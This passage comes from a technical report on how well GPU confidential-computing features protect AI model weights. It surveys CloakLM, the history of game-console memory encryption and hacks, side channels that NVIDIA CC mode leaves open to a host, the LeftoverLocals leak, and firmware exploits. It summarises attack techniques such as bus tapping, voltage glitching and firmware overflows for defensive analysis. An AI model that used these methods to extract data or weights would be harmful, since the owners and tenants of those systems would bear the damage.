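- It moves the 2 MB pages that contain the weights to random physical locations, and can reshuffle them while the model runs.
- It sends extra traffic over PCIe to slow down anyone who is copying data through that link.

The GPU's address translation keeps track of the pages, so the model runs as before. The physically contiguous share of Llama 3.1 8B's memory fell from 91% to 2.4%. A reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and Jain and colleagues found no measurable slowdown between reshuffles. The extra PCIe traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte.

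In one test, Jain and colleagues copied a GPU's memory using an existing attack and tried to reconstruct the model. They gave the attacker the model's architecture and one correct input-output pair to check against. Without CloakLM, they reconstructed up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With it, they failed even on 64 MB in the same time. They also tested an attack that records PCIe traffic, but they emulated the recording in software instead of using a bus interposer.

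The tests used NVIDIA's L40S, which has GDDR6 memory, although the paper calls it HBM. The defence doesn't depend on the type of memory, so this probably makes little difference to the results.

Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and their fairly simple attacker tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave the right answer. But each 2 MB page still holds about a million 16-bit weights in their original order. An 8-billion-parameter model has about 7,600 such pages, and a better attacker might match them using statistical patterns in the weights. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the attacker could compare each page with the original.

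CloakLM would also protect less against someone who taps the HBM wires of a running GPU, because the GPU still reads the pages in the order the model uses them. An attacker who recorded the addresses along with the data could probably work out the correct order from a single pass through the model.

CloakLM doesn't protect against the host either. Jain and colleagues assume that the operating system, the hypervisor and the drivers are trustworthy, because anyone who controls them can look up where each page went. CC mode is designed for an untrusted hypervisor, so CloakLM could add to it but not replace it.

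### What an eavesdropper would still see

Inline memory encryption would hide the contents of HBM but not how the GPU uses it. A memory chip uses the address to select which cells to read or write, so addresses and commands would normally still cross the silicon interposer in plaintext. An attacker who tapped the interposer's wires could see which addresses the GPU accessed, whether it read or wrote, how much data it moved, and when. Researchers have used patterns like these to work out the structure of a neural network.

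Counters would hide repeated writes of the same data, but not the addresses being accessed. To hide those, a GPU would have to add decoy accesses or keep moving its data around. Both would use memory bandwidth, the resource text generation needs most.

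## What do game consoles show about encrypted memory?

Game consoles encrypted fast graphics memory years before NVIDIA offered CC mode. A modern console has a CPU and a GPU on one chip, and they share one pool of memory. It sells for a few hundred dollars, so its maker can't spend much on protection. The attacker is the owner, who can keep the console for years, open it, solder wires to it and buy another if it breaks.

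PC security normally protects the owner from outsiders. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which covers a talk by Microsoft's Tony Chen, compares securing a console to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory. In slides for CHES (2002), a conference on cryptographic hardware, Andrew Huang writes that Microsoft wanted to stop owners of its first console from copying games, cheating, playing Xbox games on an ordinary PC, or using the subsidised console as a cheap PC.

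The table covers the memory outside the main chip.

| Console | Memory bandwidth | What it encrypts | Integrity checks | Graphics data encrypted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox (2001) | 6.4 GB/s | Nothing | None | No |
| Xbox 360 (2005) | 22.4 GB/s | Code and selected data | At most 4 MB | No |
| Xbox One (2013) | 68 GB/s | Regions with separate keys | Unclear | Unclear |
| PlayStation 4 (2013) | 176 GB/s | Regions with separate keys | Unclear | Unclear |
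| Xbox Series X (2020) | 560 GB/s | Memory traffic at full speed | Selected regions | Very probably |

### The original Xbox and the bus that was too fast to tap

Microsoft designed the first Xbox to run only software it had approved. When the console started, it first ran 512 bytes of secret code stored in the southbridge, the chip that connects the CPU to the disk and other devices. This code contained a 128-bit key for decrypting the next program. The southbridge sent the code to the CPU in plaintext, key included, because the console's designers assumed the buses between the two chips were too fast to tap.

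Huang (2002), in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, describes how he read the key while he was at MIT. He decided against opening the southbridge, which would have required an electron microscope. He also decided against the main memory bus. It had 128 data wires, the adapters for probing it cost about $600 each and he needed four, and the key might never cross it. (It didn't, because Microsoft had written the start-up code to keep the key out of main memory.)

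The bus to the southbridge had only ten signals, on traces that ran across the motherboard. A commercial analyser for it cost more than $25,000, so Huang designed a small tap board, had it made for $33, and soldered it to the traces. He recorded the signals with an FPGA he already had, and estimated that a suitable new one would cost about $50. Every Xbox contained the same key, so reading it once was enough to run unapproved software on all of them.

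Huang concluded that a fast bus does not provide enough security by itself. NVIDIA's case for plaintext HBM also relies on wires being hard to reach, but HBM's wires are much harder to reach than the ones Huang tapped. The traces he tapped were about 0.15 mm wide, roughly 60 times as wide as those in *Occamy*'s silicon interposer. He also avoided a bus with 128 data wires, and a single HBM3 stack has 1,024.

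He was wary of encrypting buses, too. Ciphertext looks random, so the wires switch between 0 and 1 more often and use more power. He expected power use to rise more than tenfold on the bus he tapped, which was mostly idle. This objection is weaker for HBM, whose wires are already busy when a language model generates text. Inline memory encryption also sends nothing when the bus is idle.

### The Xbox 360 and its 4 MB of checked memory

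Microsoft put an encryption engine inside the CPU of the Xbox 360. The engine picked new random keys each time the console started, so ciphertext recorded in one session was useless in the next. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 1*, by a security engineer who took the system apart, describes three levels of protection in the console's 512 MB of memory:

- The hypervisor, which controlled what the console could run, had its code and data encrypted and checked for changes.
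- Games and the rest of the operating system had their code encrypted but not checked.
- Most other data, including graphics, was plaintext.

Graphics data stayed in plaintext because the GPU and the other devices that shared the memory could not decrypt data. Game developers could ask for some of their data to be encrypted, but then only the CPU could use it.

The checks covered so little because the CPU kept its checksums on the chip, where it had only 64 KB for them. Each 2-byte checksum covered a 128-byte line, so there was room to cover 32,768 lines, or 4 MB, which is less than 1% of the console's memory. But keeping the checksums on the chip provided freshness without a hash tree, because an attacker who restored an old line could not restore its old checksum.

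This approach doesn't scale to a data-centre GPU. At 2 bytes per 128-byte line, the checksums for an H100's 80 GB of memory would take up 1.25 GB on the die, which has a 50 MB second-level cache.

### How hackers got past the Xbox 360's encryption

The first break, in 2006, exploited a software bug. The hypervisor checked only the lower half of a number that a program gave it, then used the whole number to calculate an address. Some of the upper bits of an address controlled whether the CPU decrypted and checked the data there, so an attacker could make the hypervisor read memory without decrypting or checking it. Microsoft fixed the bug with an update.

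The Reset Glitch Hack of 2011 used fault injection, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power, clock or reset signal so that the chip makes a mistake but keeps running. The chip might skip an instruction or get a comparison wrong. If that comparison was part of a check on the start-up code, the chip may accept code it should have rejected.

A reset signal normally restarts the CPU. The Reset Glitch Hack used a pulse too short to restart it but long enough to disrupt its check of the code. The hackers knew about the memory protection, since *Reset Hack Glitch* (2012), a forum copy of their explanation, mentions AES-128 encryption and strong hashing. They didn't have to break either. Once the CPU had accepted their code, its engine encrypted and decrypted memory for that code.

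A later attack did exploit the memory encryption. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* presents Bad Update, which took over the hypervisor using only software, by altering memory that the console encrypted but did not check for tampering. A given piece of data at a given address had only 1,024 possible ciphertexts per session, so an attacker could find one that would decrypt to something useful. The hypervisor almost never relied on data it read back from this memory, but one routine signed by Microsoft did. With AES-XTS, the same data at the same address has only one possible ciphertext per session.

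In October 2026, the developer Grimdoomer released Peer Pressure, a permanent software-only hack for the Xbox 360. Rob (2026) explains in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* that, during startup, the hack uses direct memory access, in which a device reads or writes memory without going through the CPU. It needs a mechanical hard drive because a solid-state drive responds too quickly. Microsoft had closed this route in the southbridge of later models. A GPU in CC mode uses firewalls against the same kind of access, and it would still need them if it encrypted its HBM.

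### Sixteen keys in the Xbox One and PlayStation 4

AMD designed the main chips of the Xbox One and PlayStation 4, which both came out in 2013. In CRN's *AMD's Xbox, PlayStation Work Led To A Big Security Feature In EPYC*, AMD executive Forrest Norrod says the chips used 16 keys for "cryptographic isolation", so that game developers didn't have to trust the person holding the console. He says the feature had to be fast because players wouldn't accept slower games.

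AMD turned this console feature into the memory encryption of its server CPUs. It then extended that encryption to virtual machines as SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, which protects AMD-based CVMs today.

Bus interposers have since defeated SEV-SNP, but a console's memory chips are soldered to the board, leaving no socket for one. Console hackers also have less use for an interposer, because they mainly want to run their own code or copy games, and watching ciphertext change doesn't directly help them do either.

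Microsoft took attacks on memory seriously. Chen writes in the abstract of his talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that the Xbox One's designers had to deal with the fact that data from flash, the hard drive and "even DRAM cannot be trusted". In these sources, neither Chen nor Norrod says whether the protection covered graphics data. The Xbox One also had a second, faster memory on the chip itself, with a bandwidth of about 200 GB/s, which nobody could tap from the circuit board.

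The keys in the PlayStation 4's main chip didn't protect the whole console. The southbridge, a companion chip, ran its own operating system from separate DDR3 memory, and fail0verflow's *PS4 Aux Hax 1* reports that hackers could copy programs out of that memory to study them. Servers have comparable companion chips with their own memory, which isn't protected by encrypting the main memory.

### A double glitch in 2026

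Norrod called the encryption a principal reason why the two consoles had "never been hacked". Both have since been hacked. Hackers got into the PlayStation 4 through software bugs, and the Xbox One lasted until March 2026, when security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss.

Gaasedelen attacked the boot ROM, the first code that runs on the Xbox One's security processor. He chose it because it is part of the silicon, whereas Microsoft could repair every other layer with an update and new keys (abstract of his talk *Hacking the Xbox One*, RE//verse, 2026). Microsoft had designed the boot ROM to resist glitches, with redundant checks and random delays that make it hard to time a glitch to a particular instruction.

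Bliss used two brief drops in the supply voltage. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* (2026), the first made the processor skip the code that turns on its memory protection. The second disrupted a copy operation and made the processor jump to data Gaasedelen had supplied. Each drop worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about 1 in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right timing took millions of restarts, which may be why XboxDynasty's *Xbox One* (2026) gives a success rate of about one in a million.

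The attack gave Gaasedelen control before the processor had derived its keys, so he could decrypt all the later firmware and run any code he liked. As with the Reset Glitch Hack, he didn't need to break the memory encryption. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) notes that Bliss works only on the original 2013 model. Weston's Microsoft presentation *Hardening With Hardware* (2018) lists glitch protection as a feature of the later Xbox One X, and XboxDynasty reports that the Series consoles are not affected either.

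Needing millions of restarts would be a problem for an attacker trying to steal a tenant's model from a GPU, because the firmware wipes the memory at each reset. It would matter much less to an attacker who wanted to forge attestation reports using the GPU's identity key, which survives a reset. Encrypting HBM would not prevent the theft of that key, so the strength of NVIDIA's security processors matters whether or not the memory is encrypted.

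### The Xbox Series X and PlayStation 5

The Xbox Series X is the best-documented case of memory encryption at graphics speeds. *Xbox Series X System Architecture* (Andrews and Grossman, 2020), a set of slides for Microsoft, describes 16 GB of GDDR6 with a bandwidth of 560 GB/s and lists "full BW crypto, integrity check regions" under "DRAM security".

"Full BW" must mean that the encryption can keep up with the full 560 GB/s. The encryption very probably covers graphics data, since the CPU cores could use only a small part of that bandwidth and the GPU needs most of the rest. The integrity checks cover only certain regions, as on the Xbox 360, but the slides don't give how large those regions are.

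The PlayStation 5's recent breaks show little about memory encryption because they attack the console's software. Code running on the console's processor gets its data already decrypted, so encrypted memory can't keep these attackers out. HotHardware's *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here* (2026) covers Relapse, a jailbreak that combines a browser flaw with a kernel flaw and works on firmware up to 13.60. *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif* (Matteo, 2026) reports a hypervisor exploit for the same firmware. A developer has since shown what looks like a kernel exploit for version 14.10, but Engadget's *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (2026) says nobody has shown a hypervisor exploit for it yet.

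### From 560 GB/s to 22 TB/s

The Series X shows that a manufacturer can afford to encrypt memory at hundreds of gigabytes per second in a consumer product. Andrews and Grossman complain in the same slides about the rising cost of the chip, so Microsoft had a good reason to leave out anything that took up much space on it, yet it kept the encryption. But the slides don't give the encryption's power use or the delay it adds, and Norrod's remarks about performance are a manufacturer's description of its own product.

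An H100 has about six times the memory bandwidth of the Series X, and Rubin has about 39 times the bandwidth of the Series X. Both are also much larger chips with far more room for encryption engines, so bandwidth per transistor is a fairer comparison.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Transistors | Bandwidth per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox Series X | 0.56 TB/s | 15.3 billion | 37 GB/s |
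| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 80 billion | 42 GB/s |
| Rubin | 22 TB/s | 336 billion | 65 GB/s |

If encryption engines take up space in proportion to bandwidth, they would need a slightly larger share of the H100 than of the Series X, and a bit less than twice the Series X share on Rubin. This agrees with the earlier estimate that AES engines would take up little of a GPU, but their layout and heat remain open questions.

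The consoles are a much weaker precedent for integrity than for encryption. Microsoft checked less than 1% of the Xbox 360's memory and only selected regions on the Series X. That suits a console, where a changed texture matters much less than a changed hypervisor. A company running a language model might want to protect all its weights from tampering, and no console in the table shows that a chip can do this at full speed.

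The attackers also differ. Console owners can work in private for as long as they like, and one success may be enough, because every copy of a game has the same content. A cloud operator who wants one tenant's weights has to attack the machine that holds them while the tenant is using it, without staff or customers noticing. But the operator may be much richer than a console hacker, and a valuable model could justify more expensive equipment than any game would.

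## What can the host still see through debug ports, registers and counters?

A data-centre GPU has several built-in interfaces for testing, maintaining and programming it. On an ordinary server, the cloud operator can use all of them, and could try to get a tenant's model weights through them without opening the GPU package. CC mode closes or restricts each interface.

| Way in | Normal use | In CC mode |
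|---|---|---|
| JTAG port | Testing and debugging the chip | Disabled |
| Management controller and its side bus | Remote maintenance | Reduced to "card health" |
| PCIe register window | Configuring the GPU | Filtered |
| PCIe memory windows | Reading and writing GPU memory | Blocked for the CPR |
| Performance counters | Finding bottlenecks in programs | Disabled in hardware |

JTAG is a standard port that engineers use to debug chips, often by reading or changing their internal state. The management controller is a small separate computer on the server's motherboard, with its own network connection and a side bus to the GPU. Technicians use it to update firmware, check temperatures or switch the machine off remotely. Nertney warns that this access "can be catastrophic" in the wrong hands. In CC mode, the GPU closes every management path that might reach tenant data and leaves only anonymous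 health information, but he doesn't list what that includes. Temperature and power readings are plausible candidates, and both vary with the workload.

Performance counters record events such as memory accesses. Developers use them to speed up their programs, but attackers have used them to work out what another program is doing.

The operator still decides whether CC mode is on. According to NVIDIA, the host can set the mode through PCIe or the management controller. A new tenant therefore can't assume that CC mode is on. Switching it off doesn't expose a running tenant's data, because the change needs a reset, which wipes the memory.

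### The 1,042 readable fields

Control registers are small storage locations that software uses to configure a GPU and check its status. The CPU reaches them through BAR0, a 16 MB range of PCIe addresses. The host needs some of these registers to manage the GPU, so CC mode can't block all access to BAR0. A filter called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of the registers, and its protection depends on the firmware that sets it up.

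Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tested this filter on an H100. Their program read all of BAR0 in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, first with CC mode off and then on.

| Result of the read | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Gu and colleagues write in their conference slides that the decoupler hides 99.78% of control registers. That figure is the share of addresses that return zero, and many of those addresses probably have no register behind them. Even with CC mode off, 92% of reads returned zero or an error. The number of non-zero values is more informative, and it fell by 99.7%, from about 333,000 to 1,042, when CC mode was turned on.

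More than 1,042 registers could be readable, because a readable register that contained zero would look hidden. The scan also doesn't show which registers the host can write to.

Nobody outside NVIDIA can say what most of the 1,042 fields mean, because NVIDIA doesn't publish its register specifications. Its open-source driver code and attestation tools mention only some of the fields. For the rest, an outsider sees a number without a name or unit. Zeros are ambiguous too, because a protected register and an address with no register both return zero.

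Many of the fields could be harmless, since the host would learn nothing about the tenant from, for example, a version number that never changes. A value that rose and fell with the workload would be more worrying, because the host could use it much like a performance counter. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them, which NVIDIA could do for 1,042 fields without documenting the whole chip.

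### Encrypted commands with readable labels

Because the memory windows are blocked, the CVM and the GPU must exchange data and commands through staging buffers that the host can read. An H100 and its CVM derive 44 session keys to protect this traffic. NVIDIA wrote in 2023 that it encrypts command buffers, synchronisation signals and other driver data as well as user data, and that this "prevents side-channel attacks on the user data".

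Gu and colleagues identified six data paths between the CVM and the GPU and found that the encryption left something exposed on five of them. They couldn't examine the sixth.

| Data path | What is protected | What the host can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers, message lengths, buffer addresses |
| Driver memory transfers | The data | How long a transfer takes |
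| Memory fault reports | Details of the fault | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Unified virtual memory | Most commands and signals | Pointers and completion signals of the set-up channel |
| Memory wiping | Commands are signed, so the host can't alter them | The commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA, which runs user programs | Unknown | Unknown |

The driver in the CVM manages the GPU by putting commands in a queue. It encrypts each command but leaves the header in plaintext, along with the queue's read and write positions. Gu and colleagues read this plaintext from the hypervisor. A host can therefore see when the driver sends a command. If the command takes up more than one slot in the queue, its length is often enough to identify its type.

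The host can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues raise this possibility but don't report testing it. The host can't write commands of its own, because it doesn't have the session key.

The completion signals are semaphores, values in memory that one side changes to tell the other that a job is finished. SEC2, the GPU's security microcontroller, sends some of them in plaintext. On the H100, SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures but cannot encrypt, and Gu and colleagues couldn't find out why.

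SEC2 wipes memory that a program no longer needs. If the host forged the signal that marks the wipe as complete, the driver might reuse memory that still held old data. The damage would probably be limited, because that data would still be inside the CPR and the GPU belongs to a single CVM. The set-up channel for unified virtual memory has a similar weakness. The host might point SEC2 to a false list of commands, but SEC2 should reject them because they lack a valid signature.

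To look for timing leaks, Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU over the whole life of a CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of it was spent handling the request. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that timed them could tell them from small ones. This leak seems minor, because these are the driver's own transfers, while weights and prompts most likely travel through the copy engines. The host can probably also estimate a transfer's size without timing it, by watching how much of the staging buffer changes.

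None of these findings exposed a weight or a prompt, which fits the slides' summary that CC mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". The sixth path, CUDA, matters most because it carries the weights, prompts and programs, but NVIDIA keeps that software closed-source.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommend three changes:

- Encrypt the metadata in the command queues as well as the commands.
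- Encrypt the pointers and signals that SEC2 leaves exposed.
- Make all requests take the same time, or add random delays.

The metadata is small, so encrypting it should add little overhead. The driver already creates a key that seems meant for encrypting the wipe commands, but doesn't use it yet. Protecting SEC2's outgoing signals could be harder if the hardware can't encrypt them. Making all requests take the same time would make every small request as slow as a 4,096-byte one.

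Letting the GPU access the CVM's private memory directly could remove much of the problem, because the queues would no longer need to be in shared memory. Linux added initial support for the necessary PCIe encryption in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, with drivers 550 and 570, so newer GPUs and drivers may behave differently.

### CC-DevTools mode

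Developers need performance counters to find out why a program is slow, so NVIDIA offers CC-DevTools, a third setting between CC mode on and off. NVIDIA's documents describe this setting in different ways.

Nertney's white paper says that in developer-tools mode the GPU is in full CC mode "except for the data paths required to run the developer tools". By this account, the encryption and the staging buffers stay on, and only the counters become available. NVIDIA's 2023 post calls the developer-tools mode a "partial CC mode" that follows the same workflow "but with security protections disabled". A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?* contrasts it with "full encryption mode", which suggests that some of the encryption might be off.

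All three sources describe the counters as open. The white paper gives the most detail and is probably the most accurate, but a user with sensitive data has no reason to rely on its accuracy. The difference narrows slightly because, according to the NVIDIA (2024) release notes, the developer tools support profiling but not debuggers such as cuda-gdb, which let a developer inspect a running program's data.

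A user could end up in DevTools mode by accident. The user who started the forum thread noticed that the example in NVIDIA's deployment guide set the GPU to this mode. A dishonest host could also choose it deliberately.

The user might not notice that the GPU is in DevTools mode, because programs run normally. In full CC mode, the driver refuses all work until the user or NVIDIA's attestation software sets a "GPU-Ready" bit, which should happen only after the GPU has passed attestation. In DevTools mode, this bit is already set. NVIDIA listed this as a known issue in February 2024 and still listed it in its August 2025 release notes. If a user skips attestation, the program would start in DevTools mode instead of failing with an error as it would in full CC mode.

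NVIDIA says that the attestation report clearly identifies a GPU in DevTools mode and that verification fails. A model owner should rely on that check, because a GPU can work without CC mode being fully on.

### Data left behind after a program ends

Without a wipe between tenants, one tenant's weights could still be in HBM, in readable form, when the next tenant arrived.

An H100 locks and wipes its memory at each reset. The firmware wipes the registers and on-chip memory too, all before opening the PCIe connection, so the host can't read anything before the wipe.

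The host is supposed to trigger a reset when a tenant leaves. A dishonest host could skip it but would gain little, because the firewall would stay in place and the GPU would not start a secure session with a new tenant until it was reset.

Without reliable wiping, one program can read data that another left on the GPU. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, describes this flaw in other GPUs from several manufacturers. The affected GPUs didn't clear local memory, a small, fast scratchpad on the die, between programs. An attacker needed only ordinary permission to run programs on the same GPU, and the code to read the leftover data could be shorter than ten lines.

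Tyler Sorensen and his colleagues at Trail of Bits used the flaw to eavesdrop on a chatbot. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, they recovered about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a piece of work. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this added up to about 181 MB per query.

That was only a fraction of the data the model used, but about 80 MB of leaked weights could identify which public model the victim was running, and the attacker could then download a full copy. The model's last layer multiplies a 128 MB table of weights by an input of only 4 KB. The input fitted in local memory, so the attacker could steal it, multiply it by the downloaded weights and get the chatbot's next word.

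The reconstructed text had some missing, repeated and wrong words, such as "Facebook" where the original probably named another company. The attack also required the victim to use a public model, and the researchers had replaced one of the chatbot's routines with a more typical version that kept the whole input in local memory.

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors. The table combines its results with the vendors' statements.

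| Vendor | Affected? | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Optional mode, from May 2024 |
| Apple | Yes | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; an M2 MacBook Air was still affected in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Some GPUs, according to Google | Software update in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | No, according to both companies | None needed |
| Intel | Not in Trail of Bits' test | None reported |

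NVIDIA may have avoided the flaw described in *LeftoverLocals* (2024) because it had faced similar leaks before. The paper cites earlier academic work that found NVIDIA GPUs leaking several kinds of memory between programs, and even between virtual machines.

AMD's fix, described in *GPU Memory Leaks*, is a new mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears its registers between them. AMD expects this to reduce performance, so the mode is off unless an administrator enables it. AMD released the update for leaks between virtual machines on the MI210, a data-centre GPU, in June 2025, about 17 months after the disclosure. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes the same kind of mode as a defence against Whispering Pixels, an attack that reads leftover image data from registers.

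A later flaw affected the GPU's main memory too. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* says that the company's Linux drivers didn't always clear this memory before giving it to another program. AMD fixed the drivers in Linux 6.10 and later, and the flaw did not affect its Instinct data-centre GPUs.

Encrypting the DRAM would not have stopped LeftoverLocals, because local memory is on the GPU die. It also wouldn't have stopped the driver flaw if the whole GPU used one key, because the memory controller would have decrypted the old data for any program that read it.

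## What can GPU firmware see, and who controls it?

An H100 contains several small processors besides the ones that run a tenant's programs. They start the GPU, manage its memory and set up its encryption. NVIDIA writes and signs all their firmware, so the cloud operator can't normally change it, and the tenant can't inspect it. Three of these processors handle most security tasks in CC mode.

| Processor | Main tasks in CC mode | What its firmware can reach |
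|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first, checks the GSP's firmware, handles settings such as CC mode | Control over what runs next |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU, agrees on keys with the CVM | The secret behind all 44 session keys, and data in the CPR |
| SEC2 | Decrypts data, wipes memory, probably sets up the CPR | Data in the CPR, and probably the GPU's identity key |

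The GSP's access to plaintext is the best documented. To read from the CPR, the driver sends a request to the GSP, which fetches the data, encrypts it and copies it to the staging buffer. Gu and colleagues recorded 453 of these reads during the life of one CVM. They were small transfers of the driver's own data. NVIDIA doesn't say whether the hardware blocks the GSP from accessing the rest of the CPR.

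The GSP also negotiates a master secret with the driver. Both sides derive every session key from this secret, so anyone who read it could derive them all.

Encrypting HBM would not by itself stop an attacker who runs code on the GPU's management processors, because the memory controller would decrypt any data those processors are allowed to read, even if the memory key were hidden from the firmware. The GPU would need hardware rules that prevent the processors from accessing the tenant's data, and those rules would be just as useful without encryption.

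### From the boot ROM to the main firmware

Secure boot is meant to stop anyone but NVIDIA from running code on these processors. Each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage before starting it. On Hopper, the chain appears to work like this:

1. On boards that have one, a separate security chip checks the FSP's firmware, which is stored in flash memory.
2. The FSP starts from its boot ROM, which is code built into the silicon, and checks the same firmware again.
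3. The driver sends the FSP the address of a small program called the FMC, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP checks the FMC and starts it.
4. The FMC copies the GSP's main firmware into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.
5. The GSP starts SEC2.

An NVIDIA engineer described the first two steps in replies in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*. The next two are in the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, which an NVIDIA engineer added in June 2026, according to the kernel's change log. (The FSP presumably compares the public key with one it already trusts, since otherwise the driver could supply any key.) Only the forum thread supports the last step, which Gu and colleagues couldn't observe because it happens inside the GPU.

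The sources also disagree about which processor handles attestation. NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2, and an NVIDIA conference talk assigns it to the FSP. The engineer in the forum thread says that one partition of the GSP's firmware signs the report. Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is fair if the user trusts all of the firmware, but the choice of processor matters more to someone estimating the damage from a single bug, because a flaw in the GSP is worse if the GSP can use the signing key. In *About CE and SEC2*, a user who asked how SEC2 and the copy engine work was told that "we do not document these further".

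### What the 64 measurements cover

The attestation report lets a remote user check the result of this boot process. It contains 64 measurements, each a hash of some part of the GPU's state. Firmware can add to a measurement but not overwrite it.

Ideally, the GPU would measure every register and all of its memory. NVIDIA's engineers call that impractical because there is too much state and they would need a correct value to compare each part against. They chose to measure only certain high-value registers, to show that the GPU has finished setting up CC mode.

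The labels on reference measurements can be unclear. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user on NVIDIA's forum asked what the values NVIDIA publishes for each driver cover. The driver itself runs on the CPU, inside the CVM, but the values probably cover the GSP firmware, which NVIDIA usually ships with the driver.

If the checks pass, the user knows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU started the expected signed firmware in CC mode, but not whether that firmware has flaws or hidden functions. Outsiders can't compare the hash with the source code because the source is closed.

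The hashes may also stay correct after an attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. But an attacker can take over a program without changing it, by making it run fragments of its own code in a different order. Hackers have used this technique, called return-oriented programming, against NVIDIA's signed firmware at least twice.

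### Bugs in signed firmware

Both attacks targeted Falcon, NVIDIA's older design for the small processors inside its chips. The H100's FSP, GSP and SEC2 use RISC-V, an open processor design. Code running at the highest of Falcon's several privilege levels, called heavy secure mode, can access "pretty much everything on the chip", according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. The hardware runs code in this mode only if it has a valid signature.

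The Nintendo Switch contains NVIDIA's Tegra X1 chip, whose Falcon derives some of the console's keys. hexkyz and SciresM ran their own instructions in the Falcon's heavy secure mode without forging a signature (*Je Ne Sais Quoi*, 2021). They gave a genuine signed program that didn't check input length more input than it had room for.

hexkyz and SciresM had already extracted keys by an easier route. After Nintendo assigned the Falcon to protect the console's start-up code, they placed the chip in a simulated environment, where it decrypted that code. Nintendo fixed this within a few months. The pair then went back to an older version of the signed program and found the length bug there. The chip still accepted that version because Nintendo could replace the program on its consoles but could not invalidate the old signature.

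NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2021) came out in the same month as their article and probably describes the same weakness. An attacker could load flawed signed firmware and exploit it to generate firmware that the chip would accept as valid. The notice covers GPU generations from Maxwell to Turing and several Tegra chips, none of which supports CC mode, and says that Ampere is not affected. It adds that the attacker needs administrator rights, which limits the risk on a personal computer but would not under CC mode's threat model, where the attacker is assumed to be the administrator.

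Ampere also had a firmware flaw. In 2021, NVIDIA sold the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card with a cut-down version of the A100's chip. NVIDIA's firmware limited the card's computing speed and left only 8 or 10 GB of its HBM usable. In September 2026, Krohn reported unlocking its full computing speed and 64 GB of memory (*FACEB13D exploit*). Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* reports that some cards reach 80 GB, though many are reliable only at 32 to 40 GB. Used cards had previously sold for about $100 to $200.

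NVIDIA encrypted the card's firmware, which should have made bugs harder to find. But it also distributed a test version of each program, encrypted with a test key that Krohn and his collaborators guessed. Once they could read the code, they found an overflow in the loader that starts the GSP's main firmware and used it to take control.

The unlock increased memory and speed on mining cards but did not expose another user's data. Ampere doesn't support full CC mode, but the A100 had a partial version, Ampere Protected Memory, which Microsoft previewed and which relied on SEC2 to guard the enclave. The Linux kernel documentation says that Ampere's loader runs on SEC2 in heavy secure mode, so a similar flaw on the A100 could have broken that protection.

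Hopper's FSP and FMC replace this loader, so the CMP 170HX exploit can't simply be ported to an H100. The newer firmware may still have similar bugs. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the GSP, and a mistake in handling any of them might be exploitable.

A dishonest host can't send these commands to a tenant's GPU because it lacks the session keys. But it could start its own virtual machine, attach a GPU it owns and try any command. If it found a bug that exposed the GPU's attestation key, it could later use that key to falsely attest that a GPU was in CC mode. This would do less widespread damage than the stolen Intel key described earlier, since each GPU has its own attestation key, which also depends on the firmware version. NVIDIA could revoke the GPU's certificate, but only after learning of the theft.

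### Revocation and its limits

NVIDIA says it introduced firmware authentication with Volta; encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and protection against fault injection with Turing and Ampere; and the on-die root of trust and measured boot with Hopper. Authentication alone was not enough, because the 2021 notice lists both Volta and Turing as affected.

Revocation lets a chip refuse an old program with a genuine NVIDIA signature, which the Switch could not do. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that CC mode should withstand. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that Hopper server systems with firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. The matrix doesn't say whether NVIDIA introduced this limit for security.

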